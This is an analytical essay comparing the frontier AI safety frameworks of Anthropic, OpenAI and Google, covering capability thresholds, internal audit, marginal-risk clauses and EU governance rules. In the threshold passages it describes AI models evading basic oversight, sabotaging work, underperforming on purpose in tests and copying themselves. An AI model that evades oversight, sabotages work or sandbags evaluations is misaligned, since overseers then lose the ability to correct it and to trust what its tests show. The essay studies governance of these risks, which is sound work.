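# Safety frameworks at frontier AI developers compared: who decides, at what thresholds, and how independent the safety judgement is

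## Safety frameworks and ordinary corporate risk management

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the level of ability at which the company will strengthen its protections, and the steps the company will take if those protections fall short. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use different names for the document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google a Frontier Safety Framework. A developer may also publish a compliance framework, a separate document that shows how it meets its legal duties.

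Large companies have long managed risk through lawyers, compliance officers, risk managers, internal auditors and board committees. These functions exist mainly to protect the company, while a safety framework is supposed to protect other people. It therefore matters a good deal how a company combines the two.

### One model, from threat to decision

When a developer wants to sell access to a new language model, its staff start from a threat model, which is a plausible way the language model could lead to severe harm. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses biological weapons as its example. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already. A model that guided would-be terrorists through the laboratory protocols would make that expertise available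 to many more people.

The capability evaluation comes next and measures how far along the path the model can take somebody. Testers may compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who attempt a task with the model's help to novices who attempt it without. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers have to try hard to draw out the model's abilities, because otherwise the test understates what a determined user could get out of it.

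The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it described in advance. In biology, several developers set the threshold roughly where a model gives someone with basic scientific training real help towards a known weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. In METR's illustration, the developer must make sure that no user, including its own staff, can get help with a weapon from the model, and must protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that nobody can steal them and run a copy without restrictions.

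The risk that remains after all this is usually called residual risk. Filters let some harmful requests through. As Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, confidence in filters also declines as attackers find new techniques, and filters do not protect against theft of the weights. The staff may use a safety case to argue that the residual risk is small enough. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

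Under METR's proposal, a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model at all, even internally for use by its own staff and systems. A developer that cannot secure the weights should lock them down as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security improves. Both outcomes are expensive, so it matters who makes the decision and who judged the residual risk acceptable.

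### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of a frontier safety framework dates from 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting several parties about it, but Anthropic published first. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's first policy to 19 September 2023. The policy included a commitment to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its models advanced beyond its safety procedures. A week later, METR published its own outline, which asked developers to state the limits of what they could handle, the protections they needed, how they would evaluate models, how they would respond if a model exceeded the limits, and how outsiders could verify compliance. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought the worry premature, since development would stop only where tests found danger. It did not expect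 voluntary commitments to be enough, and it reworded that passage a month later after readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute for regulation.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and to mitigate those risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed policy by then. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Developers also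 keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026.

### How large companies manage risk

The standard way to divide risk work inside a company is the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and security, who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and answers to the board of directors. The IIA replaced its old position paper on the model with a new statement on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new statement kept the core structure (Mims 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of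 Position on the Three Lines Model*).

Banking illustrates the model. Suppose a bank's mortgage department wants to launch a new kind of loan. Under the guidelines in the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), which national banking supervisors apply, the department has to identify and report the loan's risks and remains responsible for them after the launch. A separate risk function assesses the loan under a range of scenarios. Its head, the chief risk officer, is not responsible for earning revenue and reports directly to the board or its risk committee. If the bank lacks adequate processes for managing the new risk, it should delay the launch until it has them. Compliance officers check that the loan is legal. Internal auditors, who took no part in these steps, later examine whether the risk officers did their job. The Basel Committee notes that some banks let the chief risk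 officer veto loans but not approve them, because an officer who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later.

The risk function is only partly independent of the business. In its earlier position paper, the IIA held that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal audit is there to provide the independence that the risk function lacks.

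*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal audit should report to the board because the board needs information that doesn't come from executives. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive members work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer, for example by reporting that the method behind the figures is flawed. An auditor whom the chief executive could dismiss would be in a poor position to report such a flaw.

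### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, looked at what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made public and found no sign of a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or the three lines model. The companies had instead created unusual structures of their own. He acknowledged that they might have had arrangements they had not published.

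His main argument is about incentives. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it, and they want to finish and release it. They may play down a worrying result without quite noticing. A safety framework makes the problem worse because, if it requires a pause whenever safeguards are inadequate and a pause would be extremely costly, everyone involved has a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate. Staff could meet every requirement in the framework and still miss its purpose. Internal auditors could interview people, read the documents, sit in on meetings about evaluation results, and report to the board on whether the company had really kept to its framework.

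Anthropic later gave a similar account of its own policy. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one reason was that the old thresholds triggered such burdensome measures that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. This is useful support for Schuett because a developer is describing its own incentives.

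Schuett also sees internal audit as a way to keep the board informed, which would help it make better decisions. He cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information, but he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that whistleblowers could report to internal audit, which would let them raise concerns outside the management chain without taking sensitive information out of the company.

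He acknowledges that audits slow things down and that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He also notes that few people know both auditing and AI, and that no audit method for frontier AI existed when he wrote. The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where studies link it to stronger internal controls and less fraud. We can only guess by analogy whether it would catch a misjudged pathogen evaluation, but it seems reasonable to guess that it could answer the simpler question of whether a company did what its framework required.

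In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or their compliance with safety frameworks, although developers commissioned outside tests of their models and held security certificates. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance (who may approve a release, who may override an objection). They judge that governance audits cost the least, stay valid the longest and delay releases the least. If this ranking is right, developers have been paying for the most expensive kind of audit and leaving out the cheapest, but the paper offers no measured costs to support it.

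### Risk to the firm and risk to the public

Even an excellent audit function would not determine whose losses count. The IIA's model directs a company towards the "prioritized interests of stakeholders", who include shareholders, customers, employees and the public, and the board is responsible for the order of priority. Banks have less freedom to choose that order. The Basel Committee puts depositors ahead of shareholders, particularly at retail banks, and supervisors can impose sanctions on a bank that neglects its governance. An AI developer could therefore copy a bank's organisation chart without having an externally set ranking of interests.

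The ranking matters because a company can lose no more than it has. If the firm collapses, shareholders lose their investment and other people bear the remaining harm. In an example with invented numbers, a developer worth $500 billion expects $4 billion in profit from a release, and users would gain another $2 billion in value beyond what they pay. The model has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that would destroy the firm and do $10 trillion of harm to everyone else. An extra safeguard would cost the firm $1 billion and reduce the chance to one in 4,000.

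| Expected value, $ billion | Firm, as planned | Everyone, as planned | Firm, with safeguard | Everyone, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +4 | +4 | +3 | +3 |
| Gain to users | | +2 | | +2 |
| Loss of the firm | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Harm to outsiders | | −10 | | −2.5 |
| Total | +3.5 | −4.5 | +2.875 | +2.375 |

In expectation, the planned release earns the firm $3.5 billion and costs society as a whole $4.5 billion. The safeguard would make the release good for everybody, but the firm would spend $1 billion on it to reduce its own expected loss by $375 million. A risk manager considering only the firm's finances would therefore be right to advise against the safeguard.

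The planned release has a positive expected value for the firm as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4/500, or one in 125. For society, the chance must be below 6/10,500, or one in 1,750, so the two accounts conflict at probabilities between these thresholds. In a real company nobody would know the probability, and people would argue over whether it was nearer one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Those whose pay rises with the release have a reason to favour the lower estimate.

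The firm in the example is colder than most. Real managers would have to live through the catastrophe too, and may care about strangers. A damaged reputation also costs a firm money long before bankruptcy. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a firm-centred system is good at noticing losses to the firm, whether or not anyone is hurt. Bard's mistakes injured nobody, yet they cost Alphabet 200 times the half-billion dollars at which the invented firm would value a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

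Competition complicates the calculation. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding this one back prevents little harm. The relevant figure may then be the marginal risk, meaning the risk this model adds to what other developers' models already pose. In a related argument for version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said that a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. But if every developer reasons this way about the others, none of them will stop.

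### Should safety join the rest of the company's risk work?

One answer is that a safety framework needs ordinary corporate risk management if anyone is to enforce it. A risk department has staff and keeps records. Internal auditors at a bank can read the minutes of every decision-making body, and the Basel Committee expects senior managers to correct what the auditors find. Banks can also withhold or reclaim the pay of people who broke internal policies. A safety team would struggle to do this without allies elsewhere in the company. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues more generally that separate teams duplicate work and miss risks that none of them covers. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating this work. The IIA represents auditors and its argument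 is not about AI, but Schuett describes the same danger at an AI developer, where a board might believe that its safety framework was working without knowing that the company had never put parts of it into practice.

The opposite worry is that integration could weaken the framework. Corporate risk management works with a risk appetite, which the Basel Committee defines as the amount of risk a bank is willing to take to achieve its strategic objectives and business plan. If catastrophe is treated as one of these risks, managers can trade it against growth. Under METR's original proposal, by contrast, a developer that passed a certain point was to stop until its protections caught up, whatever the release was worth. Integration would also expose safety staff to the pressures Schuett describes, namely capture by senior managers and box-ticking.

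These views conflict less than they seem to. A company can use its auditors, records and pay rules to enforce a threshold without letting its risk department decide how much weight the threshold deserves. Banks do something similar when they delay a product they cannot yet manage safely. Somebody must also set the threshold with outsiders' losses in mind and be able to hold to it when the release is valuable. This condition is harder to meet and requires some independence from the business.

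### Four respects of independence

Independence here means being free from the business under assessment in four ways, and a person or team can be free in some of these ways but not others.

The first is pay. The Basel Committee asks banks to set the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff independently of the business lines they oversee, and to judge those staff mainly on their own objectives. At an AI developer, shares raise the same issue as salaries, because a safety researcher who owns them gains from a successful release.

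The second is the reporting line, meaning who receives the assessor's findings and who can appoint or dismiss the assessor. A bank's head of internal audit reports primarily to the board or its audit committee, which also appoints that person, and the bank should publicly announce any removal.

The third is access to information. Bank auditors should have "full and unconditional access" to records and data. An assessor who sees only what the product team chooses to share can reach the wrong conclusion, even if the assessor is honest and paid by someone outside that team.

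The banking model is least helpful on the last point, the right to publish. An internal auditor reports to the board, and the bank itself handles public disclosure. That may be enough where supervisors can inspect the bank themselves. But where outsiders bear most of the loss, a warning that goes only to the board reaches only the firm's own representatives. Some findings should still stay secret, such as a workable route to a pathogen, so it matters who decides what to withhold. Williams and Freund note that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic made that decision itself, and a third party would check its redactions only if they were significant and the model was extremely capable.

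## The thresholds side by side

Even a fully independent assessor needs a definite standard to measure a model against, and safety frameworks use capability thresholds for this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worry about broadly the same dangers, but they set their thresholds at different levels and respond differently when a model reaches them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, published on 17 April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. In late September, it added in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for training runs. It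 does not seem to have published the revision or the new framework by early December, so version 2 still applies.

### The definitions

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April it added lower ones, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks it considers significant but not severe. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds. Google's critical level for biology is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, so the shared word is misleading. Anthropic describes its thresholds without ranking them.

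| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks doing significant but not severe harm. Critical: helps such actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | High: gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the production of a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. | Known weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: replaces scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon. |
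| Cyber attack | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. | High: removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. | No threshold. |
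| Automated AI research | Acceleration: has been used to speed up AI development, with progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. |

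In biology, all three companies start with a person of modest means or training who wants a weapon. They measure how much a model helps by comparing it with what that person could have done without it. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for new weapons, is the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past makes sense because, if each model were compared only with last year's, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

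The definitions differ more over stronger actors. Suppose a model gives novices little help but lets a team of recent PhDs with several million dollars design a pathogen as harmful as COVID-19. Such a model would cross Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which describes such a team, and very probably OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google's only critical level in this area concerns actors with low to medium resources, and Google does not state how much money or skill counts as medium. But Google's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's table has no row for them, and OpenAI moved them in 2025 to a list of areas for further research, partly because it cannot properly study nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

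Anthropic's table still has no row for cyber attacks. Its four rows cover known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model would therefore not cross any Anthropic threshold just by being able to break into well-defended systems by itself, though that ability would presumably matter when Anthropic assessed whether a misaligned model could commit sabotage.

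OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe things a tester can watch a model do, such as finding a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) and turning it into a working attack. Google's threshold describes consequences, so Google's staff have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Two competent teams could agree on everything the model did in testing and still disagree about whether it had reached Google's threshold.

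The companies also track some dangers outside these three areas. Google has an exploratory critical level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet the framework's criteria, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

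Google's tracked level for misalignment covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. OpenAI has no separate misalignment threshold. It treats long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests as research topics, but requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is also High or Critical in one of the main areas.

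### How much harm counts

OpenAI gives two sets of figures. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to comply with Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the second framework's figures are at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own approach to the most serious risks and may therefore use different definitions from the law.

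In biology and cyber attack, a lower figure for harm mostly does not come with a lower capability threshold. OpenAI's compliance framework sorts models into three tiers, and tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. Tier 1 is new, but in biology it covers models that offer little more than a search engine or give minor help to experts. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same descriptions of a model's abilities for two very different amounts of harm, which suggests that the figures had little influence on where it set the thresholds.

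Google doesn't define "severe" or "significant", although it added a glossary in version 3.1. In biology, the distinction between these words separates a critical level from a tracked one, and Google requires a safety case only for models that reach the critical level. Google gives no figure that an outsider could use to dispute its classification.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deliberately avoids a legal definition and deals with California's in a separate compliance framework. For new weapons it is more specific, and has in mind events with consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19's. This is the highest bar of the three. It may also help explain the missing row for cyber attack, since even a very costly attack might not destabilise the world,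 but that is a guess.

If a cyber attack disabled hospitals, killed 300 people and cost $20 billion, OpenAI would have to count it under its compliance framework, but the attack would fall well short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. It would almost certainly not be catastrophic as Anthropic uses the word. Google might call it severe or significant.

### What a crossing sets off

OpenAI attaches the strictest consequence to a threshold. A model that reaches High in biology or cyber attack needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security controls during development. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only the security controls. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it does not plan to release the model, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would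 meet a Critical standard.

That commits OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI also writes the standard for starting again. Version 2 did not yet set that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Version 2 was apparently still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached Critical for cyber attack.

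Google recommends a security level for the model's weights at each critical level. The security levels are based on a scale by RAND, a research organisation, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. For weapons, cyber attack and manipulation, Google recommends its own level, 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for fully automating it.

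For models that reach the cyber attack threshold, Google recommends a security level designed for attackers other than states, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal them. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, and concludes that the benefit of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. Google addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and thinks they will achieve little unless every frontier developer follows them.

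Google's thresholds restrict release more than development. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge the residual risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, but not before its own staff use the model or develop it further. When a model reaches an automated research threshold, Google must also make this judgement before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not before further development.

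Further development depends only on security. Google can meet that condition by reaching the recommended level, by judging its existing security adequate (for instance, because it matches what other developers apply to similar models), or by concluding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. So Google would have to stop training a model, however capable, only if Google itself judged its security inadequate.

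Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For new biological and chemical weapons, it plans to extend its present protections, which include filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses, to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on early detection. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get round the safeguards or misuse stolen weights. This would probably require security around RAND's level 4, which Anthropic does not promise for itself.

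The gap is wider for automated research. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It also planned to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the related goal for its chemical and biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to show that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

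Anthropic is unusually frank here about what it believes safety would require and how much of that it has promised to do. But it says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations, and crossing a threshold does not by itself oblige it to delay anything.

### A year of doubled progress

The thresholds for automated research are the easiest to compare with numbers, because each company has one that concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, the scale-up would then be 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18.

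Anthropic adds several conditions. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models built without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. If all these conditions hold, the year of 81-fold progress crosses the threshold.

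Google would very probably find that the same year crossed its acceleration level, as long as its models had helped cause the speed-up, because progress at twice the usual pace is surely "substantially accelerating from historical rates". But Google gives no number, so it could also accept a much smaller increase as enough, or require a larger one.

OpenAI would not place this year at Critical by its measure of speed, because that threshold requires five times the 2024 pace. Its example is a new generation of model in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and 10 weeks at double that pace. If the 2024 pace was the same ninefold scale-up per year, a full year at the Critical pace would give a scale-up of 9⁵, or 59,049 times.

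| Scale-up over the year | Speed against baseline | Anthropic: doubled progress | Google: acceleration | OpenAI: Critical by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1 | No | No | No |
| 27 times | 1.5 | No | Unclear | No |
| 81 times | 2 | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Very probably | No |
| 59,049 times | 5 | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Yes | Yes |

The comparison assumes the same baseline for all three companies, although Google refers to historical rates, OpenAI to 2024, and Anthropic to its own fastest period without much help from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds that do not depend on speed. A superhuman research scientist would count as Critical at OpenAI in any of these years, and a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff would cross Anthropic's threshold. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes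 OpenAI as saying in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. The year of 81 times would very probably also put a model at High, since AI could hardly double the pace of research without being at least as useful as a good assistant. At High, however, OpenAI requires only stronger security.

Anthropic's definition counts expected as well as observed progress, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold based on expected progress. If computing power became scarce, the scale-up might fall to 3 times a year without AI tools, half the normal speed, but stay at 9 with them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been, but Anthropic has made clear since July 2026 that this would not cross its threshold. The factors slowing progress might go on cancelling out the help from AI, so there would be less reason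 to expect a runaway acceleration. Google's acceleration level would not apply either, because progress would be no faster than before.

### When rivals are less careful

All three companies allow themselves to argue from marginal risk, which means they can accept more risk when other developers are less careful. They attach very different conditions to this argument.

OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

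OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement of that step. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a judgement that the safeguards were adequate without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

Google sets fewer conditions. When judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models are publicly available with weaker protection. If they are, it regards the added risk of its own release as likely to be low. It may also accept security below the recommended level if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Google does not commit to announcing that it has relied on such a comparison or to remaining more careful than the rival. For automated research,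 it lists rivals' models as a reason to accept weaker security but not weaker safeguards on use.

If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute level of risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, it must disclose in a report how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not promise to remain safer than its rivals in every such case.

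Anthropic does make three other commitments about competitors. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary. Third, if one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

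The first two commitments cover the easiest situations, in which Anthropic is far ahead or everyone is careful. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover.

The argument from marginal risk is sound only if the models are real substitutes. They may not be, because an attacker may find a slightly better model much more useful, or may already have access to one service and not another. If two developers relax their safeguards in response to a careless developer's release, and the careless developer then fixes its filters, the other two models become the easier ones to misuse until their developers notice and tighten their safeguards again. The clauses also undo some of the benefit of using a fixed past baseline. OpenAI may rate a model High because it gives far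 more help than the tools of 2021, and then accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model gives the same help in 2026.

### Can a vague threshold bind?

The companies defend flexible thresholds on the ground that nobody can yet measure these abilities well. Anthropic has the best evidence for this because it tried tighter rules first. Its original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that Anthropic would have warning from its tests while models were still some way from a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the buffer when it revised the policy in October 2024. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for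 stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the ability did not warrant them at the levels it had originally considered.

The objection is that when a threshold is vague, a company can always find that its model falls on the convenient side. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why this is a concern. In February 2026 the company described it as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. Each change may well be an honest clarification, and Anthropic gave reasons for all of them. But a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company interprets it and can also rewrite it as its models approach it.

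Some critics think the bigger loss is the weakening of commitments to act. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, including that version 3 gave up unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. If that is right, sharper thresholds would not help much, since even a clear threshold achieves little when crossing it doesn't require any action.

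The immaturity of evaluation science justifies keeping the choice of tests flexible, but not leaving everything else open. Google could decide how many deaths count as severe, as OpenAI has done, and a developer could decide in advance whether it will stop training while it works on its safeguards. Neither decision requires better evaluations, because both are about how much risk to impose on other people.

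When measurements are uncertain, a developer can still err on the side of caution. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to show that its models were below an earlier threshold for AI research, and thought its assessments were becoming too subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. An imprecise threshold can constrain a developer quite well if the developer must act whenever it is in doubt. But the companies chose to take these steps in particular cases, and they could choose differently next time.

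OpenAI has since argued for measurable thresholds shared across the industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested setting these partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity threshold would be much harder to reinterpret than "substantially accelerating". But perplexity measures general ability, not danger, so developers or governments would still have to agree on how much ability is too much.

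## What the law requires of a developer's internal governance

The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois let developers set their own capability thresholds, but regulate how they manage themselves around those thresholds. The EU goes furthest, describing how responsibilities should be divided within the company. The American states mostly require a developer to publish its own arrangements, and can penalise it for departing from them. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware also have a duty to oversee the central risks of the business, which courts developed decades before the first safety framework.

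### Four jobs under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms that come with high capability), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) explains how a company might organise itself to do this. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

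The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Ownership, which means managing the risks, goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research. Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Assurance goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or independent body on whether the company's measures are adequate. This structure is nearly the same as the three lines model, with the board above the three lines.

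Suppose the head of research thinks a new model is ready for release, but the chief risk officer thinks the tests understate what it can do. Under this arrangement, the risk officer is also a senior executive and is not responsible for shipping products. An auditor can later tell the board committee whether the objection was properly considered. But the Code does not give the risk officer a veto or require the committee to consider the dispute before the release.

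The arrangement is also only one way to comply. A developer that adopts it, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Another developer may divide the jobs differently to suit its structure, and must give internal auditors a role only if it has them. So the Code encourages, but does not require, the internal audit functions that Schuett could not find in 2023.

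The people in these jobs must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible, since safety tests compete for it with research and products. The Code is less strict about pay than the Basel Committee's guidelines for banks. It mentions incentives and "sufficient independence" only as one of several possible signs of a healthy risk culture.

At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the developer has to assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the full, unredacted framework. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

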